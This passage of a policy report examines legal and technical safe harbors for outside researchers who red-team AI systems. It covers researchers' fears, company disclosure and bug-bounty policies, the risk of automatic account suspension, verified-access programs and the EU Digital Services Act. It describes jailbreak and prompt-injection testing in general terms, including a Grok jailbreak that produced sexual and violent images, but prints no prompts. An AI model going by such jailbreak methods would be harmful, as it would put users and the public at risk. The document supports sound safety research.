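The paper does not report how many people described each problem. Its authors also warn that their sample leaves out researchers who chose not to do safety work, had no access to the companies' systems, or feared legal liability. Those people would probably have reported more fear. But the authors were arguing for a safe harbor, which gave them a reason to emphasize the obstacles. Their themes are therefore more useful for understanding how fear could distort research than for estimating how often it does.

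Nadine Farid Johnson of Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, summarizing a 2025 paper by 34 experts, writes that many researchers who find flaws in AI systems report them to nobody or to only one of the affected developers. The experts attribute this to the lack of a shared reporting system as well as the lack of legal protection, so fear explains only part of the underreporting.

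### The record on social media

Social media is the closest comparison, because researchers there also depend on companies for accounts and data. In October 2020 Facebook demanded that Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University end Ad Observatory, a project in which volunteers installed a browser extension that recorded the political ads Facebook showed them. The researchers refused. Facebook did not sue, but in August 2021 it disabled their accounts, which also cut them off from its official research tools. The company cited a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission, which publicly rejected that explanation.

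The dispute led researchers to found the Coalition for Independent Technology Research in 2022, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026). In September 2023 the Coalition surveyed people who studied X, formerly Twitter, which had recently ended free academic access to its data and sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate. The Coalition emailed its members and several academic lists, and 167 researchers replied. They reported that 30 projects had been canceled, 47 had stalled, 27 had moved to other platforms and 47 were continuing. Of the 167 researchers, 104 (62%) worried about possible legal action over their data or findings, as Dang reported for Reuters.

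Most respondents, however, said they canceled or paused projects because of the change in data access. X now charged up to $42,000 a month for data, and nearly every researcher Dang interviewed said they couldn't afford its prices. Later accounts of the survey don't consistently distinguish researchers who worried about a lawsuit from those who canceled projects because of that worry. Snurb.info's *The Closure of the Twitter Academic API* (2024), a set of notes on a conference talk, says that over half of the researchers canceled projects for fear of being sued. Josephine Lukito, who helped run the survey, said in Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023) only that about half or slightly more were concerned.

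At least one researcher, who was studying how people discuss rape on X, moved the work to another platform, citing both legal risk and doubts about data collected without X's official tool. But people hurt by the changes were more likely to answer the survey, so it cannot show how common such decisions were. The survey also came six months before a judge dismissed X's suit, so it cannot show whether that ruling reassured anyone.

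Publication counts are another way to look for missing research. *RIP Twitter API* (Murtfeldt, Alterman and colleagues, 2024) found 27,453 studies that used Twitter data between 2006 and 2023. The annual number had risen every year until 2023, when it fell by 13%. The true fall may have been smaller, because the team counted in mid-December, before databases could have listed all of that year's work. The team expected larger falls later, because many of the 2023 papers probably used data from before Twitter ended free API access. The count cannot separate the effect of the price of data from the effect of fear of a lawsuit, and researchers had reason to worry about both. Twitter had also threatened to sue those who kept their old datasets, according to *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025).

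The decline is relevant to AI testing to the extent that researchers feared losing an account or facing a lawsuit. The part caused by price has little relevance, because anyone can buy access to most leading models fairly cheaply.

### Pressure from the US government

A company's promise can't protect researchers from political pressure, just as it can't protect them from criminal law. In 2023 a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives subpoenaed the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university program that studied disinformation, on the theory that its research was a form of censorship. The Observatory also faced private lawsuits. It lost its funding and leadership, and by June 2024 it was closing down.

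In May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions on foreigners whom the government considered responsible for censoring Americans. In a cable that December, the State Department told consular officers to check whether applicants for H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners, had work histories in fact-checking, content moderation, compliance, or trust and safety (protecting a platform's users). Officers were to try to refuse anyone who had done such work.

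Later that month, after the European Union had fined X, Rubio barred five people from the United States. One was Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate. Ahmed was a permanent resident. Rubio declared him deportable, but a court temporarily blocked his detention.

The Coalition challenged the policy in court in March 2026. The government replied that any chilling effect was subjective, because the Coalition could not show that the policy targeted its members. Chief Judge James Boasberg disagreed, because Rubio had already acted against the leaders of two member organizations and had threatened to add more names. On July 14 Boasberg suspended the policy while the case continues, finding that it probably violates the First Amendment. On November 4 the court granted the Coalition's request to clarify what the suspension covers, according to the docket kept by the Knight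 First Amendment Institute, which represents the Coalition.

Because the Coalition had to prove that the policy had harmed it, the case produced unusually specific evidence of people holding back. Noncitizen members would not put their names on its report about the state of the field. Some who lived in the United States skipped its 2025 meeting in Berlin because they feared border officers would not let them return. Emma Briant, a British visiting professor at Notre Dame, told the court the policy had led her to censor her writing and public speaking. These statements come from people who want the policy to end, but they describe specific decisions those people made as well as their fears.

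Most of this evidence concerns social media. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research (2026) says the policy also targets people who study the effects of AI, and an AI tester with a background in trust and safety would fit the description in the cable. Matias (2026), in *Protecting Science from Government Intimidation*, describes an early-career computer scientist who worked on online safety. After the policy appeared, the scientist stayed home instead of giving talks abroad and changed research focus.

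Matias also cites a representative January 2026 survey of US scientists, in which 47% had reframed their work and 36% had abandoned plans for at least one project because they feared negative consequences. The survey covered the administration's science policies in general, and Matias gives no sample size. It shows that political pressure can change research on a large scale, but it doesn't measure how much the visa policy changed AI testing.

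### How much research is missing

Researchers have published a lot of work on jailbreaks despite the bans and threats. Longpre and colleagues cite about twenty papers from 2023 and early 2024 alone that found weaknesses in released models, many using methods that the companies' terms prohibited. They also describe OpenAI's enforcement as often lax.

No AI developer appears to have sued a good-faith tester. OpenEvidence sued business rivals, and OpenAI accused the *New York Times* of hacking but never brought a legal claim over it. The lack of lawsuits is only modestly reassuring, however, because a company can easily close an account, and a threatening letter may never become public.

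On this evidence, deterrence probably affects which tests people run, and who runs them, more than the total amount of testing. Longpre and colleagues found that most outside testing focused on OpenAI's models and Meta's Llama models, which researchers can run on their own computers without risking a ban. Researchers also had other reasons to choose these models, since Llama's weights were available and OpenAI's models were powerful and popular. Still, a cautious researcher had good reason to choose either over Midjourney. The people most likely to hold back are those with the most to lose, such as noncitizens, early-career researchers and anyone whose other projects depend on the same account.

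The large number of published papers does not show whether bans and legal threats deter research, because nobody knows how many more there would have been with better protection. An experiment could give a clearer answer. Organizers would recruit several hundred potential testers, including doctors, journalists and others who had never tested an AI system, and ask each to register the tests they would like to run. They would then randomly assign participants to receive a company's written promise not to sue, that promise plus a guarantee against account suspension, or no protection. After a year, the organizers would compare how many of the registered tests each group had completed, on which topics, and whether they had published the results.

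Such an experiment would need a company's cooperation. Without it, researchers could study what happened after OpenAI extended its legal promise to some safety research in early 2024, when most of its competitors did not. They could compare how the number and subjects of published tests changed for OpenAI's models and for its competitors' models, although ChatGPT's growing popularity would make any difference harder to interpret.

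## Promises not to sue: the legal safe harbor

OpenAI's legal promise of early 2024 follows a practice that software companies had used for years. A company that wants outsiders to report security flaws in its software publishes a disclosure policy, which sets out what they may test, how to report a flaw and when they may publish it. Because looking for flaws can itself break hacking and copyright laws, many of these policies include a legal safe harbor. GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, promises not to sue participants in its bug bounty or report them to the police over accidental or good-faith violations of its rules. Disclose.io publishes a template, *Safe Harbor*, that any organization can copy. HackerOne says the US Justice Department and the federal cybersecurity agency recommend such statements.

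In January 2022 the Knight First Amendment Institute proposed similar protection for researchers and journalists who study social media. As Longpre and colleagues describe it, the protection would cover anyone who followed set rules and could later justify their actions in court. Platforms would still have to protect their users from misuse.

Longpre and colleagues applied the idea to AI in March 2024 in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a paper with 23 authors, most of them academics. Over 350 people signed an accompanying open letter. According to ARVA, a nonprofit that helped write the letter, the signers argued that the public needs independent tests of high-impact AI systems, that companies' policies can discourage these tests, and that companies should offer basic protections and fairer access. In the paper, Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two separate promises,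 one about lawsuits and one about suspended accounts.

### What the company promises

Longpre and colleagues drafted the wording of the legal promise. A company that adopts it promises not to threaten or bring legal action against anyone who does good-faith research and follows the company's disclosure policy. Covering threats matters because a lawyer's letter can stop a tester who can't afford a defense. The draft also adds four narrower promises.

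The company gives up any claim under section 1201 of the DMCA that a tester circumvented the technology protecting its service. The Copyright Office has since concluded that this section generally doesn't cover jailbreaks, but a court could disagree, so the waiver still has some value.

The company also agrees to treat the research as authorized under the CFAA and similar state laws. This goes further than a promise not to sue, because the access is illegal only if it is unauthorized. The company's promise does not bind prosecutors, but they would find it harder to prove that access was unauthorized if the company had permitted it in advance. However, this clause refers only to "your security research", while the proposal as a whole covers any behavior that a usage policy forbids. A company that copied the text could argue that it never authorized a test for sexist images.

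Next, the company waives any terms of service or usage rules that would forbid the research. Otherwise, the company would be inviting tests under its disclosure policy that its contract prohibits. The waiver covers only the research. For example, a tester could ignore OpenAI's ban on automated extraction when using a script to measure refusals in Hausa, but not when collecting text to sell.

Finally, if someone else sues the researcher, the company will take steps to make it known that the research was done in good faith. This is the weakest of the four promises. The paper's abstract describes the safe harbor as "indemnifying" safety research, which normally means covering a person's losses, but the draft doesn't require a company to pay anyone's legal bills. A company also cannot waive rights that belong to others. Midjourney could agree not to sue an artist for making it produce copies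 of film stills, but the studio that owns the film could still sue.

### What the researcher must do

In return, researchers must test only the systems the company has opened to testing and promptly report what they find. They may not disrupt the service, destroy data, invade anyone's privacy or make the product worse for other users. If a chatbot reveals another person's data, they must stop, report it immediately and delete every copy. They must keep the details of a flaw confidential for an agreed period after reporting it, usually 90 days, and may not release them at all if doing so would break the law.

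These duties come from software security, where a company can usually fix a flaw within the 90 days. Many AI flaws cannot be fixed this way. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They quote Google's explanation that fully preventing jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible" and OpenAI's statement that some problems "cannot be fixed directly". In such cases the delay mainly gives a company time to add a filter or warn its users.

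For other flaws, 90 days may be too long. Keeping a software hole secret protects users from attackers who could exploit it. But a chatbot that tells tuberculosis patients in Hausa to stop their treatment harms them without any attacker, and secrecy leaves them exposed. The draft lets a company and researcher agree on a different period, but it has no separate rule for urgent warnings to the public.

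### Who decides what counts as good faith

Under the draft, researchers don't apply for protection or show credentials. If a dispute arises, protection depends on how they behaved, so a hobbyist who followed the rules has the same protection as a professor. The company therefore can't reserve protection for people it likes. However, nobody can be certain of protection before starting a test. HackerOne advises researchers to ask the company first when a plan is borderline.

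Longpre and colleagues based their definition of good faith on the Justice Department's, but widened it from security flaws to any unwanted behavior that a usage policy forbids. HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* also covers any "unintended outcome". The statement drops the department's requirement that a person access the system "solely" for research, which should help people with mixed motives, such as a reporter who wants both a safer product and a good story. But it still requires researchers to use the findings primarily to make the AI system or its users safer. That wording fits poorly when the victims, such as women whose faces appear in fake nude images, never use the product.

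Longpre and colleagues consider it most important that the company not be the sole judge of a researcher's good faith. In 2024 Meta and Anthropic both reserved "final and sole discretion" over that question. Such a promise gives researchers little protection, because a company that wants to sue can decide that they acted in bad faith. Without that power, the company would have to persuade a court of bad faith, and the researcher could use the promise as a defense.

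A court case is expensive even for a researcher who wins, so HackerOne recommends that the researcher and the company first try to agree and, if they can't, look to best practices in the field. HackerOne also says that a company should not withdraw protection retroactively after a disagreement. Best practices give less guidance in AI than in software security, because AI researchers still disagree about basic questions such as whether to publish the prompts that made a model fail.

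### Four hard cases

An artist who checks whether an image generator copies film stills, as Southen did, is testing for behavior that usage policies commonly forbid, so the 2024 draft covers the subject. The artist's purpose fits less easily, because it may be to protect other artists, while HackerOne's definition requires the findings mainly to serve the safety of the system or its users. Artists gathering evidence for their own copyright lawsuit would have an even weaker claim. Meta's license for Llama 2 ended a user's access if the model's outputs became part of an intellectual property case.

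A journalist who publishes the details at once breaks the rule on delay, however important the story. In July 2026 the security company Mindgard showed a reporter a simple prompt that did not explicitly ask for sexual or violent images but made Grok, the chatbot of xAI (now SpaceXAI), generate them, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026). Under the 2024 draft, a journalist who tested such a prompt and printed it immediately would lose protection. It is less clear whether a story that described the images but withheld the prompt would also lose it, because the draft requires secrecy only about "vulnerability details". Losing the safe harbor would not make publication illegal. Ordinary law would apply, and X's failed suit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate suggests that a company would struggle to recover losses caused by bad publicity.

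A rival company can qualify, because the rule does not depend on who the tester is. If employees of one AI developer reported that a competitor's chatbot gave out poison recipes, their employer's identity would not count against them. But HackerOne warns that reverse engineering or copying a system to build a competing product may not be good faith. That exclusion would probably cover what OpenEvidence accused Pathway Medical of, using prompts to learn how OpenEvidence's medical AI worked. A company that tests a competitor's product and advertises the results is a less clear case. The results may be accurate and useful to the public, but a court could find that the company used them mainly for marketing.

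A tester who posts a working jailbreak before reporting it clearly loses protection. Ninety days after the report, the draft permits publication unless the law forbids it, even if the jailbreak still works. But the definition of good faith also requires people to design their research to avoid harm, and publishing a prompt that anyone could use might not meet that requirement. The safest course would be to publish the success rate and a general description of the method, but not the exact wording. The 90-day wait may also fail to protect other developers. The Grok prompt had already worked on ChatGPT, so a tester who reported it only to OpenAI and published it 90 days later would have given Grok's maker no warning.

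### Arguments for and against the promise

The argument for a promise not to sue is that outsiders find flaws that companies miss, and that fear of legal action keeps some of them from looking. The evidence that testers fear account bans is stronger than the evidence that they fear lawsuits, and no AI developer appears to have sued a good-faith tester, so the promise might change very little. The best reason to make it anyway is that a company that never meant to sue gives up almost nothing by saying so in writing, while a university's lawyers gain a document they can rely on when deciding whether to approve a study.

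Longpre and colleagues argue that the security policies companies already use to protect researchers cover traditional problems, such as breaking into another person's account, but leave out most of the harms that usage policies list. Piao and colleagues' review supports this claim. Of the 264 companies, 96 had no public channel for reporting flaws, and only 48 mentioned AI flaws in their policies. About two-thirds of those 48 policies included some form of safe harbor, compared with 18% of the policies that didn't mention AI.

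Even the policies that mention AI often exclude the kinds of flaw that AI researchers study. Piao and colleagues counted how often companies accepted or excluded each kind:

| Kind of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements presented as fact) | 1 | 6 |

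Companies exclude a type of flaw from their bug bounty policies mainly to avoid paying for reports of it. But because a safe harbor often protects only research that follows the policy, the exclusion can also leave the tester without legal protection. The companies' reasons for excluding jailbreaks don't justify withholding that protection. Google noted that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, which is as good a reason not to sue the tester as it is not to pay a bounty.

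Another objection is that the promise would give misusers an excuse. A scammer caught using a chatbot to write phishing emails could claim to be studying its safeguards. Longpre and colleagues answer that the promise protects only people who obeyed the law, reported what they found and avoided harm. A scammer could send the company a report as cover, but the harm to victims would still count against the claim. Longpre and colleagues concede that others may weigh the risks differently and that the effect on misuse needs more study. However, the legal promise on its own poses little risk because it leaves a company free to close accounts, which is how companies deal with most misuse.

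The hardest objection to answer is that a company can withdraw a voluntary promise. Anthropic reserves the right to change its policy at any time, although the old policy still applies to vulnerabilities that researchers disclosed before the change. A researcher who is halfway through a study and has not yet disclosed anything would not have that protection. A company that adopts HackerOne's AI safe harbor needs HackerOne's staff to switch it off, but this prevents only hasty withdrawals. HackerOne calls a safe harbor a "binding commitment", but courts have had little chance to test that because AI developers have held back from suing researchers.

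Legislation would be more durable and could protect researchers from criminal charges, which a company can't do. Stanford HAI urged policymakers in 2025 to make a safe harbor for good-faith research a top priority. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes terms against retaliation, but in the United States testers still depend mainly on what each company chooses to promise.

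### Company policies since 2024

None of the seven companies that Longpre and colleagues compared in early 2024 offered a full legal safe harbor for research into harmful outputs. Anthropic and Meta protected only security research, and each kept the final say over who qualified. Inflection and Midjourney offered no protection. The paper's table also lists Google as having none, but its text includes Google among the companies with some protection for security research. Cohere made no explicit promise not to sue, but it allowed "intentional stress testing" if testers reported harmful outputs immediately and used them only to document the attack.

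OpenAI came closest. After reading an early draft of the paper, it extended its safe harbor in late January 2024 to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". The paper welcomes the change but calls its scope unclear. The word "academic" also makes protection depend once again on who the researcher is, which could exclude artists or journalists. OpenAI did not reply when the authors emailed to ask about research exemptions from its usage policy.

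In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty that accepts reports about some harms beyond security, such as an attacker's hidden text making an AI agent leak a user's private data. General jailbreaks are out of scope, though OpenAI may reward other flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix. The announcement doesn't mention legal protection. On its disclosure page, OpenAI welcomes hackers "acting in good faith" and refers them to the bug bounty for detailed rules, but doesn't promise not to sue. Anyone who relies on the 2024 promise when studying harmful outputs must also reconcile it with the current usage policy, which forbids "unsolicited safety testing".

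Anthropic's promise covers security only. Its bug bounty policy of May 2026 excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, and asks people to report them to a separate email address. The company still claims "final and sole discretion" to decide whether someone acted in good faith, more than two years after Longpre and colleagues criticized that phrase, although it now says it will generally presume good faith in anyone who follows its guidelines. It also asks researchers not to reveal even the existence of a vulnerability until it gives written permission, and the policy sets no deadline for doing so. Anthropic does offer some people bounties for attacking its safeguards, but its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) describes that work as invitation-only.

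A security policy can't simply be extended to cover harmful outputs. Anthropic's, for example, lets researchers exploit a vulnerability only as far as they must to prove that it exists. One successful break-in proves that a login page is faulty, but measuring how often a model gives dangerous advice in Hausa may take hundreds of attempts.

xAI also separates the two subjects. A contact file on its website, which expired in June 2026, told people to email reports of jailbreaks to its safety team and to send security reports through HackerOne. The file promised no legal protection for either kind of research. It did protect xAI, by limiting what a participant in its bug bounty could recover from the company to $200.

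Meta's 2024 promise covered only privacy and security problems in Llama 2, such as making the model reveal its training data, not harmful outputs in general. By 2025, according to Piao and colleagues, Google had a separate channel for reports of abuse risks but excluded jailbreaks. Microsoft, which was not in the 2024 comparison, had revised its rules on AI flaws more often than any other company in their sample. It accepted reports of inputs that reliably make a model produce "highly unexpected output", which includes some behavioral problems as well as security ones. But a company can pay for such reports without promising not to sue the people who look for them.

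### HackerOne's standard text

In January 2026 HackerOne (2026) published a standard promise that any of its customers can adopt for their own AI systems. It covers security research as well as tests for unintended outputs and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. The adopting company waives conflicting terms to a limited extent and promises not to sue or report good-faith researchers, even if they bypass its technical protections. If someone else sues them, the company will confirm their good faith on request. The promise covers only research that the tester reports to the company while its program is active, so a researcher who published refusal rates without reporting them to the company could not rely on it.

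No major AI developer appears to have announced adopting HackerOne's AI safe harbor. HackerOne's launch statement named no adopters. It listed Anthropic, General Motors and Goldman Sachs among HackerOne's customers, but customers have to opt in to the AI safe harbor separately. The AI safe harbor field is blank in HackerOne's record of Anthropic's May 2026 policy. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to CyberScoop's request for comment at the launch.

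HackerOne's older promise, introduced in 2022, covers only security research. HackerOne describes it as widely adopted and now turns it on by default for new programs, although a company can opt out.

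## Protection from account suspension: the technical safe harbor

A company that promises not to sue a tester can still close the tester's account. Under the second promise Longpre and colleagues asked for, the technical safe harbor, companies would not respond to good-faith research by suspending accounts or imposing other technical penalties, such as tighter limits on how many requests a user can send.

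A promise not to suspend researchers' accounts is harder to keep than a promise not to sue them. A company's lawyers decide case by case whether to sue, and they can read the researcher's explanation first. Account enforcement has to cover millions of people, so companies leave much of it to software that uses only the account's activity.

### Why software mistakes testers for attackers

Companies use classifiers, programs that estimate how likely a message is to break the rules. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company may temporarily limit access to a model once suspicious activity passes certain thresholds, and the checks may occasionally flag legitimate research. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* explains that warnings to API customers depend on violations across the customer's entire account. If a university lab shares one account, one student's requests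 for poison recipes could bring a warning for everyone.

Careful testers may be the easiest to mistake for attackers. To measure a refusal rate, a researcher has to repeat a forbidden request many times, change its wording systematically and record which versions work. Someone looking for a usable jailbreak does the same. The researcher plans to publish the rate and withhold the prompts that worked, but the messages don't show that intention.

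Suspensions also deter researchers more than attackers. An attacker can return with a new email address and someone else's credit card, but a researcher who returned and published under a real name would be admitting to evading a ban. Longpre and colleagues warn that researchers may therefore avoid studying the weaknesses that attackers exploit.

### How many researchers a detector would catch

A hypothetical company has 10 million accounts, of which 10,000 are malicious and 1,000 belong to researchers. Its detector gives every account a suspicion score and flags those above a threshold. Because researchers behave like attackers when they test the system, the detector flags 90% of the researcher accounts and 90% of the malicious ones, along with 0.1% of all other accounts.

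The detector flags 9,000 malicious accounts, 900 researchers and 9,989 ordinary users, about 19,900 accounts in all. Researchers make up 4.5% of the total, so the company's staff would rarely come across one. Yet nine out of ten researchers would lose their accounts if the company suspended everyone it flagged.

The company could move the threshold. The table adds two more invented settings: a lower threshold that flags 95% of attackers and researchers and 1% of everyone else, and a higher one that flags 60% and 0.01%.

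| Threshold | Malicious accounts flagged | Researchers flagged | Ordinary users flagged | Researchers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 9,500 | 950 | 99,890 | 0.9% |
| Original | 9,000 | 900 | 9,989 | 4.5% |
| Higher | 6,000 | 600 | 999 | 7.9% |

Lowering the threshold catches another 500 attackers, but it also flags 50 more researchers and about 90,000 more ordinary users. Raising it spares 300 researchers but lets 3,000 more attackers through. As long as researchers and attackers get similar scores, the company misses ten more attackers for every researcher it spares, so it needs other information to tell them apart.

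Registering in advance could protect some researchers from suspension. If 600 of the 1,000 researchers registered and the company exempted them from automatic suspension, the number flagged would fall from 900 to 360. The 400 who didn't register would face the same risk as before. The company would also have to check the 600 genuine applications and any from impostors. If 100 attackers applied and reviewers caught 90 of them, the other ten would get accounts that the software couldn't suspend.

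Appeals would also help researchers who never registered, but they require more work. If the company suspended every flagged account, and all 900 researchers, half of the ordinary users and a fifth of the attackers appealed, it would receive about 7,700 appeals. Reviewing them at half an hour each would take two full-time reviewers a year. If the reviewers believed 5% of the attackers who appealed, 90 attackers would get their accounts back. Every researcher would also lose access while waiting for a decision.

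Real users may appeal less often. The totals in Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* work out to about one appeal for every 29 bans in the first half of 2026. Fewer appeals mean less review work, but a researcher who doesn't appeal stays banned. The workload may still be growing, since Anthropic banned nearly eight times as many accounts in that period as in the previous six months. Anthropic warns on its appeals page that replies are taking longer than normal.

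### Approval by universities and nonprofits

In 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research that follows the disclosure policy. Companies would also promise to reinstate researchers they had wrongly penalized, and not to restrict research on the grounds that it might hurt the companies' interests. The proposal offers two ways to distinguish researchers from attackers, one before the research starts and one after a suspension.

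The first option is to let trusted outside organizations, such as universities and nonprofits, decide who gets access. Each organization would receive its own API keys, the codes that identify who is sending requests, and give them to researchers it approved. The company could trace any misuse to the organization and hold it responsible. Longpre and colleagues suggest that the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US government program that shares computing resources with researchers, could help choose the organizations. They cite a precedent from social media, in which the University of Michigan acted as the intermediary for researchers using Meta's data.

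This arrangement shifts the checking of applicants from the company to people who know them. The company no longer reads each application, so it has a harder time turning away a critic. But companies would keep some control over access, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a company might accept only a few partners or leave out the more critical ones.

If organizations must answer for their keys, a university that could lose access for all its researchers has a reason to reject the riskiest tests, which may be the most useful. People without an institution would also need someone to vouch for them. Longpre and colleagues name Masakhane, a research community for African languages, as a suitable organization. It might approve a Hausa speaker with no university post, but an artist like Southen has no obvious equivalent.

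### Appeals with reasons and an independent reviewer

The other option, for companies that won't share control over access, is to publish their criteria, answer applicants within a fixed time and give reasons for each decision. A suspended researcher could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer. In early 2024, Longpre and colleagues compared seven companies and found an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

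Their detailed version combines appeals with registration. Before starting, researchers fill in a form with their affiliation, API key, timeline and the forbidden topics they plan to test. If the software later flags an account that has no form on file, the company may suspend it. If there is a form, the company checks three things:

- whether the account belongs to a recognized research institution
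- whether the violations match the registered topics and dates
- whether the researcher has broken the disclosure policy, for example by publishing a flaw without warning the company

A company that still has doubts can suspend the account, but it must explain why to the researcher's supervisor or institution. The researcher can then appeal. The company may ask the head of the researcher's department to confirm that the institution supports the work. Longpre and colleagues suggest limiting the whole appeal to about 30 days.

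Thirty days is a long time for someone comparing two versions of a model, because the company may replace one of them before the appeal ends. The form also suits exploratory work poorly, since testers often don't know what they will find, and the company would learn from it in advance which weaknesses a critic is looking for. Unlike the legal safe harbor, which depends on how a researcher behaved, this version of the technical one depends largely on who the researcher is. Requiring a recognized institution would exclude Southen, a co-author of the proposal.

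### What companies offer in 2026

Companies now run two kinds of program for outsiders. The older kind gives researchers free or cheaper use of a model, and OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* and Google's *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research* describe two examples. Since 2022, before it sold Claude commercially, Anthropic has given access to selected researchers who study safety and AI's effects on society, according to *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*.

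The newer kind of program verifies people's identities and then relaxes some safeguards for security work. OpenAI started with *Trusted access for cyber* in February 2026 and now calls its program Daybreak. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* opened in September.

| Program | Who qualifies | What the company lifts | Explanation of refusals |
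|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access | Researchers at academic or other research organizations; nonprofits that do research | Nothing; it gives up to $1,000 in credits | Email notice, with no promise of reasons |
| Google Gemini Academic | Academic researchers, including PhD students | Some rate limits; it also gives credits | No promise of reasons |
| OpenAI Daybreak | Adults for the Blue tier; organizations for Blue or Red | Some refusals of security requests | Support staff cannot explain failed identity checks |
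| Anthropic Cyber Verification | Individuals for the lowest tier; organizations for all three | Some cybersecurity safeguards | General grounds only; applicants may try again after seven days |
| Google Fairwind | Organizations only | Limits on who can use a specialized security model | Google promises a reply only to eligible partners |

In all five programs, the company decides who gets in. Anthropic's top tier, which covers tests of systems such as power grids, is the only partial exception, because the company reviews those applications together with the US government. None of the programs provides for an independent reviewer.

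The credit programs make research cheaper but don't protect researchers from account suspension. OpenAI invites proposals on how people could misuse its models and on approaches to red teaming, but it holds grant recipients to its usual policies. A researcher could therefore win credits to study misuse and then lose the account for doing so. OpenAI directs researchers who are suspended this way to its ordinary appeals process. It also reviews applications only once every three months and says successful applicants typically wait another four to six weeks for their credits, so someone who wanted to test a newly released model could wait four months to start.

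The verified programs relax safeguards for people who use a model to test other systems, such as a bank's website. They give little help to someone testing the model itself. A researcher who wants to know whether Claude gives poison recipes in Hausa needs to test it with the same safeguards that ordinary users have, but has no guarantee against being banned for the attempts, whether or not they succeed. Anthropic says that its usage policy still applies in full to approved users and that its program doesn't change safeguards in other fields, such as biology. The policy's clause on jailbreaking requires prior authorization but doesn't explain how to get it.

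Even for security research, individuals get less access than organizations. OpenAI offers them only the Blue tier, which leaves the standard safeguards in place on its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. Individuals must also have a paid plan and a physical security key, and Daybreak isn't available in every region. To get access from Anthropic, users must generally let it keep their data so that it can monitor for misuse. That may be awkward for researchers who have confidential material or are investigating Anthropic.

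Access for biology research is even more restricted. OpenAI's *Life science research special access program* is for selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. It lets models give these institutions more detailed answers on subjects that could be used for both medicine and weapons, but still blocks help with making weapons.

### Favoritism and dangerous capabilities

The 2024 complaint was that personal connections affected who got access. Identity checks have probably reduced that problem in the lower tiers. An independent researcher can send Anthropic a photo ID and a description of the work, and the company aims to decide within two days.

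The checks can still go wrong in ways that applicants cannot correct. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher wrote that Anthropic had verified them instantly, but OpenAI kept rejecting them even though its identity check had succeeded. The researcher added that support staff said they could do nothing. This is one person's account, but OpenAI does say that its support staff can neither override a verification decision nor give details of the checks behind it. OpenAI has also apologized for a technical error in verification that led it to remove some individuals' access and make them reapply.

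In the higher tiers, being a customer or a large institution matters more than knowing an employee. Google tells applicants to Fairwind to contact their Cloud account team. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) noted in July that Google had published no selection criteria for an earlier version of its security model. By September, when Fairwind had over 650 partners, Flynn (2026) said in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* that governments, operators of critical infrastructure and major technology platforms would come first. OpenAI considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", a standard loose enough to let the company favor people it already likes. There is no public evidence that any of these programs has rejected someone for criticizing the company, but such evidence would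 be hard to find if refusals came without explanation.

The companies have a serious reason for wanting to know who their users are. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level on its scale of dangerous capabilities. A model that can find and repair a hole in a hospital's network could also help a criminal break in. Flynn argues that early access gives defenders time to secure their systems before attackers can exploit the same capabilities. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that asking for identification and professional details won't prevent all misuse, but says it reduces the risk when combined with other safeguards.

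That reasoning justifies checking anyone who receives a powerful model with weaker safeguards. It applies less to people who test the public product, because anyone else who typed the same prompt could get the same answer. Some check is still reasonable, since a tester protected from automatic suspension could keep trying for much longer than an ordinary attacker. But a university or nonprofit could confirm the tester's identity and purpose instead of the company, which would give the company less control over who scrutinizes it.

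The companies have a weaker case for keeping their reasons for refusal secret. Detailed explanations could teach impostors how to get approved, but a company could tell applicants which requirement they failed without revealing how it detects fraud. An independent reviewer could see the rest of the file in confidence. Anthropic took a partial step in October by publishing general grounds on which it may refuse an organization, including doubts about the organization's identity and work that mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers.

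The number of researchers also doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. In July 2026 OpenAI announced free access through 2027 for 100,000 academics, each of whom can invite four collaborators, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026). The program is meant for people who use AI in science and mathematics. If OpenAI can select that many academics to use its models, it could probably also register the much smaller number who want to test them, and have a person review their accounts before suspending them. Artists, journalists and hobbyists would still need another way to qualify.

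## The right to platform data under the EU Digital Services Act

Neither kind of safe harbor lets a researcher see what ChatGPT has told other people. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms and search engines, can make companies share such records. Article 40 gives researchers a right to data held by services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, designates these services as very large online platforms or very large online search engines. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, lists Meta, TikTok, Temu, Booking.com and Pornhub among the designated services, and the Commission added ChatGPT in August 2026. The Commission can fine a company that breaks the law up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

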